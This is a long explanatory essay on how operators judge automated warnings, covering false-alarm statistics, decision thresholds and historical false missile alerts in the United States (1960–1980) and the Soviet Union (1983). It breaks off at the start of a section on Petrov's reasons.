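# When operators rightly override automated warnings, and what makes their doubt possible

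## What a false alarm is and when doubting it is justified

In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at a missile-warning centre, correctly judged that a computer's report of American launches was false. In many kinds of skilled work, sensors and software now alert people to possible missiles, stalling aircraft, infections in hospital patients or mistaken trades when a measurement crosses a limit. No such system is free of errors, so the person who receives a warning has to decide how far to believe it.

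That person is the *operator*, whether officer, pilot, nurse, trader or reviewer. A *false alarm* is a warning raised when the condition it reports is absent. An *override* is a decision not to take the action a warning calls for. An override is *correct* if the facts later support it, and *justified* if it was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. Operators can trust warnings too much or too little. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated cue without weighing other available evidence, and *alert fatigue* is declining attention to warnings after many false or irrelevant ones. Even an operator with good reasons for doubt may lack *latitude*, meaning the authority, time and protection from blame needed to act on it.

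An operator can doubt the signal, the system's interpretation of it, or the prescribed response. When a monitor warns of falling blood oxygen, a nurse may doubt the reading because the clip has slipped off the patient's finger. When a racing heart sets off a deterioration alert, the reading may be accurate but the interpretation wrong, because the patient has just climbed stairs with a physiotherapist. If the patient really is deteriorating, the nurse may still doubt the standard infusion of fluid, since it could harm someone with a failing heart. Withholding the fluid may then be correct even though the nurse accepts that the warning is true.

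These differences affect how false alarms are counted. *From perception to response*, a 2026 review of wearable monitors on hospital wards, recommends that researchers report technical and physiological alerts separately and state how they decided which alerts were true. Without that information, a published share of false alarms is hard to interpret.

### Why most warnings of rare events are false

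Signal detection theory, a framework from the 1940s, treats a warning system as a device that takes a noisy measurement and compares it with a threshold. If danger is present, a warning is a hit and silence is a miss. If there is no danger, a warning is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. Readings from dangerous and safe situations overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits, but it also turns some correct rejections into false alarms.

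Suppose danger is present on 1% of the 10,000 occasions when a system could warn. That 1% is the *base rate*. The system detects 95% of the dangers and sounds an alarm on 5% of the safe occasions.

| | Danger present (100 occasions) | No danger (9,900 occasions) |
|---|---|---|
| System warns | 95 hits | 495 false alarms |
| System stays silent | 5 misses | 9,405 correct rejections |

Of the system's 590 warnings, 95 are true, or about 16%. This share is called the *positive predictive value*. It is low even though the sensor is working as designed, because safe occasions outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, and 5% of the safe occasions is more than 95% of the dangerous ones. The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of warnings that are false. A manufacturer can correctly quote a false alarm rate of 5%, because the system warns on 5% of safe occasions, while a nurse correctly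 complains that 84% of its warnings are false.

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) points out that car collisions are so rare that even an alarm with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is imminent. Warning systems in use in other fields have similar or worse records. *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value*, a 2012 paper on clinical monitors, reports that 80–99% of alarms are false. For *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African air traffic system and judged 313 false.

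The positive predictive value therefore depends on where a system is used. If danger is present on one occasion in ten, 68% of the warnings from the sensor in the example are true, but if it is present on one occasion in a thousand, fewer than 2% are. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) produced laboratory alarms that were true anywhere from 10% to 90% of the time by changing only how often faults occurred. They suggest that operators learn this percentage from experience, but not the underlying hit and false alarm rates.

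Designers often deliberately lower the share further. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) describes the "fail-safe approach", in which designers set thresholds very low to miss as few dangers as possible. If the readings in the example follow the usual bell curves, lowering the threshold until the sensor catches 99 dangers instead of 95 raises the number of false alarms from 495 to about 1,660. That is roughly 290 extra false alarms for each extra danger caught, which may be worthwhile for a reactor but unreasonable for a photocopier.

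### What a second sensor can add

The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before any warning, the odds of danger are 1 to 99. A warning is 19 times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not (95% against 5%), so its *likelihood ratio* is 19. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a warning are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. That gives 19 to 99, which is a probability of 16%, as before.

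If a second sensor of equal quality, working from its own data, stays silent, the odds of danger return to 1 to 99, a probability of 1%, because silence is 19 times less probable when the danger is real (5% against 95%). Counting cases gives the same answer, since the second sensor will be silent for about 5 of the 95 true warnings and about 470 of the 495 false ones, and 5 in 475 is 1%. If it had also warned, the odds would have risen to 361 to 99, a probability of 78%. An operator who can consult such a sensor has *independent confirmation*, which is evidence from a source that does not share the warning system's data or faults.

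If the two sensors do share a fault, the calculation fails. Suppose that 396 of the 495 false alarms come from a common processor whose errors set off both sensors together. The second sensor now stays silent during only about 98 of the false alarms instead of 470, but still during about 5 of the true warnings. When it is silent, the probability of danger is therefore near 5%, five times what the operator would suppose. Agreement loses even more of its value, because two warnings together now mean danger only 19% of the time, hardly more than one warning did. An engineer who tested each sensor separately would not find the problem, because each still detects 95% of dangers and sounds on 5% of safe occasions. Part of the trouble in the West African air traffic system came from such a shared point, the misaligned fusion of aircraft position data.

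Silence can also mislead when the second sensor is switched off or cannot yet detect the hazard. The sensor is then silent whether or not there is danger, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the operator's estimate of the probability of danger should stay at 16%.

### When a probably false warning still deserves action

Knowing the probability of danger does not settle what to do. Write p for that probability, C_false for the cost of a needless response and C_miss for the cost of failing to respond to a real danger. Acting costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, and holding back costs p × C_miss. Acting is the better choice when

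p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

At 16%, this means acting whenever a miss is more than about 5.2 times as bad as a needless response. People who leave the building for a fire alarm they believe to be false are right to do so, because walking downstairs takes so little effort. When the response is itself a catastrophe, as with a retaliatory launch, C_false is enormous, and the threshold can rise to near certainty.

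Medicine and computing use the same rule. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but at no lower risk, and so treats a missed cancer as four times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. He also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. For warnings, this means that C_miss is only the harm that acting would have averted, which may be less than the whole harm of the danger. If the prescribed response would avert only a tenth of the harm, C_miss is that tenth minus the cost of the response itself, and the threshold for acting rises. If the response would do no good, no probability of danger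 justifies it. The nurse with the unsuitable infusion can therefore be certain of the diagnosis and still be right to override the warning.

Suppose a miss does 30 times as much harm as a needless response. The threshold for acting is then 1 in 31, or 3.2%, so an operator who has only a warning with a 16% chance of being true should act every time. Such an operator has no basis for obeying some warnings and ignoring others that look identical. Manzey and colleagues describe the rational policy in that position as all or nothing, and contrast it with probability matching, in which people follow warnings about as often as they expect them to be true. If a needless response counts as one unit of harm, obeying all 590 warnings causes 495 units, while obeying a random 16% of them causes about 2,470, nearly all from missed dangers.

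Selective doubt therefore requires further evidence. In the example, an operator who consults the independent second sensor and acts only when both warn loses about 167 units instead of 495. Each check is worth making if the loss it causes, including any harm from the delay, is less than about half the loss from one needless response. When the sensors share a fault, the check is worth nothing, because the probability of danger stays near 5% even if the second sensor is silent. That is still above the 3.2% threshold, so the operator should act whatever the second sensor shows.

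It is unclear how much of this carries over to a real console. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) stresses that reasoning of this kind applies only to "small-world" problems, in which the decision maker can list the possible states and their consequences. A hospital that has logged thousands of sepsis alerts comes fairly close to that. An officer watching for a nuclear attack that has never happened has no base rate to look up, and any figure would be a guess about politics. The rule can still show whether the choice would change across the range of reasonable guesses, but it cannot supply the guess or reveal a possibility that nobody thought to list.

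### The operator as a second detector

An operator who checks warnings does much the same job as a second sensor. In Sorkin and Woods's model (*Systems with Human Monitors*, 1985), an automated monitor makes a preprogrammed decision, and the person it alerts examines the data and confirms or rejects that decision. Both watch "partially correlated noisy channels", meaning that each can err and their errors partly overlap.

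Sorkin and Woods's main result is that the threshold designers usually choose, the one that would be best if the alarm worked alone, is not the best for the alarm and operator together. The running example suggests why. If an operator with the same 95% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate, and with independent evidence, checks the original alarm's warnings, needless responses fall from 495 to about 25. But the pair catches only 90 dangers, because the operator wrongly dismisses about 5 of the true warnings. If the alarm's threshold is then lowered so that it detects 99% of dangers, the pair catches 94 dangers with about 83 needless responses. That is nearly as many dangers as the original alarm detected alone, with a sixth of the needless responses. However, the operator now has about 1,760 warnings to check instead of 590, and may check them less carefully as they accumulate. Sorkin and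 Woods therefore argued that the alarm's setting should take the operator's workload into account.

An operator does not always improve on an alarm's performance. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) calculates the best performance a human and an alarm can achieve together. It measures sensitivity by d′, the number of standard deviations between a detector's average readings with and without danger. A human and an alarm that each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the alarm has a d′ of 2 and the human 1, the best possible result is about 2.06, so the human adds almost nothing. These maximums assume that the operator gives the alarm exactly the weight it deserves and that the two have uncorrelated information, though Meyer and Kuchar expect some correlation in practice.

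An operator can do worse than with no alarm by trusting a poor one too much, or worse than the alarm alone by trusting a very good one too little. Douer and Meyer (2019) observed too little trust in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. They asked students to sort defective items from sound ones with the help of a red or green light. Students whose own d′ was 1 reached only 2.0 when working with a light whose d′ was 2.3, so they would have scored better by always following the light.

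Warning systems also influence people when no warning is sounding. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes *compliance*, which is acting when a warning sounds, from *reliance*, which is trusting that nothing is wrong when none does. Douer and Meyer describe a compliant operator as one who quickly attends to the alarm and begins to respond, and a reliant operator as one who gets on with other work while the alarm is silent. Both terms refer to behaviour and, as *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (2016) notes, neither implies a particular state of mind, so a pilot who follows a warning only because the rules require it is still complying.

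In the example, an operator could reasonably doubt every warning and still rely on the system's silence, because only 16% of warnings are true but silence is correct on 9,405 of 9,410 occasions. It is less clear whether people make this distinction. Manzey and colleagues cite some experiments in which false alarms reduced only compliance with warnings and others in which they also weakened reliance on silence. An override can also involve both compliance and reliance. An operator who dismisses a warning because a second sensor is quiet is relying on that sensor's silence, and needs to know how often that sensor misses real events.

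### Correct, justified and famous overrides

In the earlier example, with a cost ratio of 30 and an independent second sensor, an operator who overrides whenever that sensor is silent will do so 475 times. All of these overrides are justified, and about 470 are correct. In the other 5, the same reasoning leads the operator to let a real danger through. A colleague who ignores every warning out of irritation is correct 84% of the time, but none of those overrides is justified at this cost ratio.

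People find it hard to judge the two operators by their reasoning. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the quality of the thinking behind medical decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients and adds years of life for the rest. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died, although the students had the same facts about the risk both times. With only 20 students, the size of the effect was uncertain. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending, and found a larger effect. Even people who said that outcomes should not count showed the bias.

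Outcomes can be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey allow that when others can't find out what the decision maker knew, a bad result may be a clue to it, and that a run of results can correct people's beliefs about the odds in similar cases. But once a judge has all the information the decision maker had, a single result adds nothing about the quality of the decision. An investigator who asks whether an operator was right to doubt a warning therefore has to reconstruct what was on the screen at the time and try to set aside what happened afterward.

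Famous overrides are also a biased sample. "We do not usually set up commissions of inquiry" into decisions that turn out well, Baron and Hershey remark, and routine correct overrides leave little record. A wrong override is more likely to appear in an accident report, as a warning that someone ignored. The correct overrides that people retell are the few in which the stakes were enormous and the operator was proved right. Suppose that in several of these stories the operator noticed something odd about the warning. Judging whether oddness is a good reason for doubt requires the likelihood ratio, which compares how often false alarms look odd with how often true warnings do. The stories include only false alarms that looked odd. They leave out the operators who noticed the same oddness, doubted the warning and were wrong, and those who noticed it and obeyed.

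Different kinds of evidence fill different parts of this gap. Case reports can show how a doubt arose and what the operator could see, but not how often such doubts are right, and witnesses usually know the outcome when they give their accounts. Field records can give rates if someone has judged whether each warning was false. This can be hard to judge, because if a nurse treats a patient who then stays well, either the warning was false or the treatment worked. Experimenters decide which warnings are false and can change one condition at a time, but they mostly use volunteers, small stakes and frequent danger (40% of the items in Douer and Meyer's task were defective). Organisational studies examine how rules, staffing and habits of blame give operators latitude or take it away. They tend to cover a handful of workplaces, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of any one arrangement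 from everything else about the workplace.

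## False missile warnings in the United States, 1960 to 1980

The United States government investigated its worst false missile alarms soon after they happened and has since declassified many of the papers. These cover routine warnings, with counts, as well as the famous alarms, so they give some idea of how often officers had to disbelieve their displays. The fullest account dates from 1980, when two false alarms in four days led the Senate Armed Services Committee to ask Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater to investigate.

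### Two kinds of sensor and three kinds of conference

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describe a system that used two kinds of sensor. Infrared detectors on satellites picked up the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch, and radars on the ground picked up the missile itself minutes later. The senators call this "dual phenomenology", meaning that the sensors respond to physically different things. Some natural events look like a rocket motor to an infrared detector, but they should not also produce a radar echo that moves like a missile. Radar could therefore independently confirm a satellite's warning or provide a reason to doubt it.

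Waiting for the radar used up scarce time, because a missile launched from Soviet territory would arrive in about 30 minutes, and one launched from a submarine would arrive sooner.

Four command posts received the warnings. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command, was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), in Nebraska, controlled the nuclear bombers. The National Military Command Center was in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre was in Maryland. All four received data directly from the satellites and from the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles. The other radars reported only to NORAD, which analysed their data and sent the results to the other three posts. An officer at SAC could therefore check NORAD's report of a submarine attack against direct sensor data, but depended on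 NORAD for radar evidence of land-based missiles.

When the data were ambiguous, the posts conferred by telephone. Duty officers held a *missile display conference* to evaluate a detection. If NORAD's commander thought a threat possible, a *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect the forces. A *missile attack conference* would have added the president. Hart and Goldwater give these counts:

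| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Over 18 months, duty officers met about twice a week to consider a possible threat, and none of the 147 detections was an attack. The figures don't measure how well the same officers would have recognised a real attack.

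All the routine conferences followed a real physical event or a change in the sensors' position or configuration. NORAD officials told the senators that computers and communications equipment also sent false information, perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of these errors before June 1980. Such errors led to two of the four threat assessment conferences.

The other two began with real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the West Coast mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the conference call. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that one of three radars had reported the launch "with high confidence", and that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started a more urgent call that included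 the Secretary of Defense. The officers considered doing so, but the call remained a threat assessment conference. Odom called the experience "chilling", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), and wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left. The conference of 15 March 1980 concerned four missiles that Soviet submarines had launched in training. Odom (1980) wrote in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible paths of one missile covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

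Sometimes the order in which sensors reported was enough to raise doubt. In June 1978, a false alarm came from PARCS, a radar that would see incoming missiles only near the end of their flight. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, told Brzezinski that an attack had been very unlikely from the beginning because sensors that detect missiles earlier in flight should have reported first. The conference about the alarm lasted seven minutes.

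### The moon in 1960 and the sun in 1967

The first radar of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, at Thule in Greenland, began operating on 30 September 1960. Five days later it picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a potential missile threat. The radar could detect missiles about 3,000 miles away, and its designers had not allowed for echoes from an object 240,000 miles away.

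Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a magazine profile of the engineer Brainerd Holmes, describes "a frantic flap" across the continent that ended after Holmes, woken at home by a telephone call, guessed the cause. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, repeats the story that the system put the certainty of an attack at 99.9%, but points out that accounts differ on whether the officers panicked or calmly checked. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a classified history written for the Defense Department by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives a much calmer account, in which the system had predicted no impact points and both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false. If that is right, the officers did not need to know that the moon had caused the alarm, because they noticed that the impact predictions a real attack would have produced were missing.

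The alarm of 23 May 1967 was harder to dismiss, because several radars were disrupted at once. *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*, by Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, reconstructs it from solar records and the memories of people who were there, some of whom co-wrote the paper. An enormous burst of radio noise from the sun interfered with the early-warning radars in Greenland, Alaska and England. Officers took it for jamming, which commanders at the time regarded as a potential act of war, and readied aircraft for launch. The interference was real, but the officers mistook its cause. The three radars appeared to corroborate one another, but the sun was above the horizon at all three sites, so a solar burst could affect them all just as enemy jamming could.

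The Air Force had started a small solar forecasting centre in 1965 and soon moved it into Cheyenne Mountain, beside NORAD's decision makers. Its forecasters used solar observations to persuade senior officers that the sun was the likely cause. They took about ten minutes to work this out, according to National Geographic. The aircraft stayed on the ground. If they had taken off, the disturbed radio conditions might have made them impossible to recall.

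Knipp and colleagues rely partly on memorial tributes to the forecasters' commander for their account of who persuaded whom, and an Air Force history they quote is vague about the incident. It is therefore uncertain how close the aircraft came to taking off. But their account does identify a source of doubt that the warning system lacked. Specialists had their own data about a natural cause of false alarms and could brief the people making the decision, which they would not have been there to do two years earlier.

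### A simulated attack in November 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, wrote an explanation for President Carter, which Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*. A test scenario had entered the live warning system, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false, since test scenarios are meant to resemble attacks.

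Sensor data contradicted the scenario on NORAD's display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The radars that should have been tracking them were working normally but detected nothing, and the satellites had detected no launches. By Brown's account, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed such discrepancies within a minute, and the threat assessment conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. Wright (2015) adds in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that relations with Moscow were fairly calm that week, which encouraged scepticism. That was reasonable by Bayes' rule, since a warning is more likely to be false when an attack is less likely beforehand.

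It is less clear how soon NORAD itself doubted the warning. Its officers told Hart the following month that almost from the outset they had seen "a very high probability" of a false alarm. But according to the headline of a later National Security Archive document collection, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the missiles appeared that an "attack was underway". That is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Brown was reassuring a president and the officers were answering a critical senator, so both had reason to emphasise early doubt. Accounts of the military response also conflict. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert, but according to Wright, bomber crews went to their aircraft. The accounts agree that ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard.

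The best-known story about this alarm may instead describe the one on 3 June 1980. In a 1996 memoir, Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, retold Brzezinski's story that Odom woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time and said that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places this on 9 November, and Gates's mention of exercise tapes fits that date. But the hour and the numbers fit 3 June better. That alarm began just before 2:30 a.m. in Washington and showed 200 missiles, then 2,020 more, and Odom recorded that he had monitored the conference call overnight and found it "eerie". Gates may have merged the two alarms.

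### The alarm of 3 June 1980

A minor false warning preceded the next serious alarm. On 28 May 1980, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the alternate centre in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Nobody went on alert, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

Six days later the fault returned and lasted longer. The sequence below combines Hart and Goldwater's account, Brown's account to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and Budura's NORAD chronology in *3/6 June False Indications* (1980). The documents' clock times differ slightly, so some minutes are approximate.

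| Minutes after first display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and seconds later 200 |
| 2 | SAC sends its alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 3–4 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch; SAC's display has cleared, and crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
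| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 24 | The duty officer upgrades the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Secretary of Defense, the president's airborne command post, near Washington, taxied into position for take-off. By then the submarine missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's display, and the senior watch officer told the crew to hold.

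The false numbers came from a message meant to show that the telephone lines were working. NORAD sent it continuously to the other command posts in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Investigators concluded that a faulty 46-cent chip had replaced some zeros with 2s at random, so that 000 could become 002 or 200. The chip was in the device that prepared messages for transmission, downstream of the computers that analysed the sensor data. NORAD's own displays received data by another route and stayed normal, and its officers had no screen showing what they were sending to the other command posts.

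The explanation is persuasive about where the fault occurred but less so about exactly what went wrong. Random 2s do not explain the 9,000 missiles of 28 May, or the 6 that the Pentagon's display showed when the fault recurred on 6 June. Brown later told Carter that engineers could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

### Three reasons for disbelief

Air Force personnel told the Senate investigation that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. They gave three reasons: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow any pattern that a real launch would produce, and the command posts were seeing significantly different data when they should all have seen the same.

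The second reason must have been hard to miss. The missile count jumped from 2 to 200 in seconds and disappeared, and then a different kind of missile appeared. Soon after the missile display conference began, a display showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed. Officers had to talk to one another to notice the third kind of discrepancy, because nobody at any single post could see all the displays.

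The strongest of the three reasons is that working sensors had detected nothing. Erratic numbers and conflicting displays are good evidence of an equipment fault, and they allow an officer to disregard the warning. But a fault can coincide with an attack, so disregarding the warning only returns the officer to the earlier estimate of the probability of an attack. The sensor evidence lowers that probability directly, because satellites and radars that should have detected hundreds of missiles had detected none. Officers also had this evidence in all the computer alarms. In November 1979, the attack on the screen looked plausible, and officers relied on the lack of sensor detections to reject it.

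Senators Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were wrong, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. The senators thought checklists would help officers under extreme pressure, but doubted that anyone could write one for every possible scenario.

The three reasons also come from interviews conducted after everyone knew the outcome. Brown's memorandum to Carter, written within days of the alarm, supports the first reason. He explained that the sensor indications appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so duty officers knew from the start that the alarm was probably false.

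### Whether the human part worked

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the machinery had produced erroneous information, but "the human part correctly evaluated it and prevented any irrevocable reaction". They also defended SAC for starting its bombers' engines, and the reasoning in the previous section supports them. Even a very improbable warning can justify starting engines, because this does little harm and can be reversed, while bombers caught on the ground would be lost. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) gave Carter a similar argument, that because SAC no longer kept armed bombers permanently in the air, it had to raise the alert of those on the ground on any warning, "however unlikely".

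The events after the first few minutes are harder to defend. From the start, officers had sensor data that contradicted the display, and NORAD told them early on that nothing had been detected. Yet the Pentagon convened its first conference 14 minutes into the alarm and moved to a more serious one, a threat assessment conference, 10 minutes later, after NORAD had assessed the information as false. Hart and Goldwater say the second conference was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. If so, it was a strange choice, because a threat assessment conference set off protective measures of its own. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off as a result and stayed up for several hours. None of the official accounts explains why the duty officers could not have declared the display broken and closed the matter.

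The repeat of the false warning on 6 June raises the same doubt. NORAD had returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to try to reproduce the error, and SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. The Pentagon handled this alarm better. It convened a missile display conference two minutes after the first display and ended it two minutes later, after NORAD said it had no confidence in the data. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that no threat assessment conference followed, although a 1981 report by Congress's auditors mistakenly lists one. But SAC kept its alert going for another 13 minutes, until after the false numbers had stopped appearing.

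So the senators were right about the most important decision, since nobody came near to ordering a retaliatory strike. But the officers' disbelief had surprisingly little effect on the steps short of a strike. They had enough evidence to doubt the warning, and apparently did, but they lacked a quick and accepted way to stop the procedures it had started.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, is more critical of the whole organisation in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that the same false alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, when nervous officers might have launched bombers. Sagan also thinks that officials were slow to learn because they blamed a cheap chip or a wrongly loaded tape to avoid admitting faults in the system's design.

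The first claim is plausible but concerns events that did not happen. The second has better evidence. In 1979, test software reached the live displays in a way that NORAD could never reproduce, but newspapers reported after Pentagon briefings that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of money. After the alarm, Brown assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had eliminated any possibility of a recurrence. That may have been true of test data, but the rules did not address the message format that caused the next alarm, seven months later. Officials did learn something between the two alarms, since NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980.

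### Repairs, and the risk of ignoring a real alarm

After June 1980, NORAD did more than replace a chip. It changed the line-check message so that it no longer contained a count of missiles. It also added software to check that each outgoing message matched its input, and a display that showed its own officers what the other posts were receiving. An alarm would now sound at NORAD if a message reporting missiles went out. The command centres also kept a voice line open so that an officer could tell the others at once that a display was false. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's General Accounting Office, NORAD also obtained the separate test facility it had once been refused, at a cost of $16 million.

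The most important change for the officer at the console was to the order that SAC's duty officer alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of an attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's report with the data arriving directly from the sensors. According to Budura, SAC would not act until NORAD had expressed some confidence in the warning or the direct sensor data showed an attack. The comparison that officers had made informally on 3 June became part of the procedure, although it would briefly delay the response to a real attack. The change may have worked. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command writing in the early 1990s, found that the warning system kept failing after 1980 without setting off alerts, though the other repairs could also explain this.

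Brown warned Carter in July 1980 that some unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alarm, and said that the country would have to go on relying on the people who read the displays. He had already seen the danger that a run of false alarms could lead someone to ignore a real one, and in the June memorandum from the Department of Defense he had told Carter that he was determined to prevent this. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, had complained after the 1979 alarm of a "complacency" about handling such events. At SAC, at least, the false alarm of 3 June did not dull the response on 6 June, when crews again ran to their aircraft because of a similar display.

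## The Soviet alarm of September 1983 and the Russian alarm of 1995

In the American computer alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers could compare a false display with working sensors that had detected nothing. Stanislav Petrov could not do this on 26 September 1983, because his false warning came from a satellite and no other kind of early-warning sensor could yet have detected the missiles it reported. The evidence about that night is also thinner than for the American alarms. The Soviet alarm became public only in the 1990s, when a retired general mentioned it in his memoirs, and most of the detail comes from interviews that Petrov gave fifteen years or more later.

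### What the satellites looked for

Soviet ground radars could detect a warhead only after it rose above the horizon, which gave Soviet leaders at most about 15 minutes' warning. A satellite that detected a missile soon after launch could extend this to perhaps 30 minutes. The Soviet satellites were called Oko, a Russian word for "eye". In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) used the satellites' orbits and the physics of infrared light to work out how the system probably operated.

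Nine satellites took turns watching the American missile fields, each from near the top of a long elliptical orbit. From there, about 32,000 km above northern Europe, the United States appeared as a thin strip at the edge of the earth, and a rising missile soon stood out against black space instead of sunlit cloud. The detectors probably also admitted only a narrow band of infrared, which hot exhaust gases emit strongly and cold air absorbs. Sunlight reflected from low clouds passed through so much cold air that little of it reached the satellite. The same air hid a missile until it had climbed at least 10 km, which delayed detection by about a minute.

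The satellite on watch that night was Cosmos 1382. Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lay on a straight line between the satellite and the sun. Forden and colleagues suggest that clouds were high above the base, with little air over them to absorb reflected light. Near the autumn equinox, the angles allowed such clouds to act as mirrors instead of scattering sunlight in every direction. As different clouds reflected the sun, the computer counted one launch after another. Designers had chosen the satellite's grazing view to keep sunlight out, but it allowed this rare and very bright reflection to reach the sensor.

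Forden and colleagues call this a guess, but it fits with the Soviet Union apparently starting to use a satellite over the Atlantic as a backup the following year, so that at least one of two viewing angles would always be free of reflections. Petrov gave a similar explanation in TIME's *Stanislav Petrov, Russian Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017), comparing the flashes to a child playing with a vanity mirror.

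### Petrov's shift

Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel, was in charge at Serpukhov-15, a secret centre south of Moscow that received the satellites' data. He described the night to a Danish journalist, Libak (2004), in *Nuclear War*. Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a red button marked "Start" began to flash on his panel. Through a glass wall he could see a missile base flashing on a large map of the United States. The Sun Journal, an American newspaper, reports that 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped up and looked towards him, and that he shouted at them to sit down and get on with their work.

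The system then reported four more launches. Petrov said in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike" and that the computer rated the warning's reliability as "highest". He called his superior at the warning system's headquarters on a direct encrypted line and stammered that this was insane. The superior had received the same alarm automatically and replied, "I can see it; take it easy; do your job." Petrov believed he and his crew had 8 to 10 minutes to reach a judgement. He then reported that the alarm was false.

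Retellings often say that Petrov kept the alarm from his superiors. The Arms Control Association, for example, writes that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow. The BBC article first says that he decided not to report the launches, and later that he phoned army headquarters to report a malfunction. In Libak's fuller account, headquarters already had the warning and Petrov declined to confirm it.

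The accounts differ on smaller points too. Libak puts the flashing base on the east coast, although the missile field was in Montana. Petrov was standing in for a friend in her version, and for a sick colleague in the version from Chatham House, a research institute in London. Such differences are normal in a story retold over decades, but some of the other differences between the accounts affect how good his reasons for doubt were.

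### Testing his reasons

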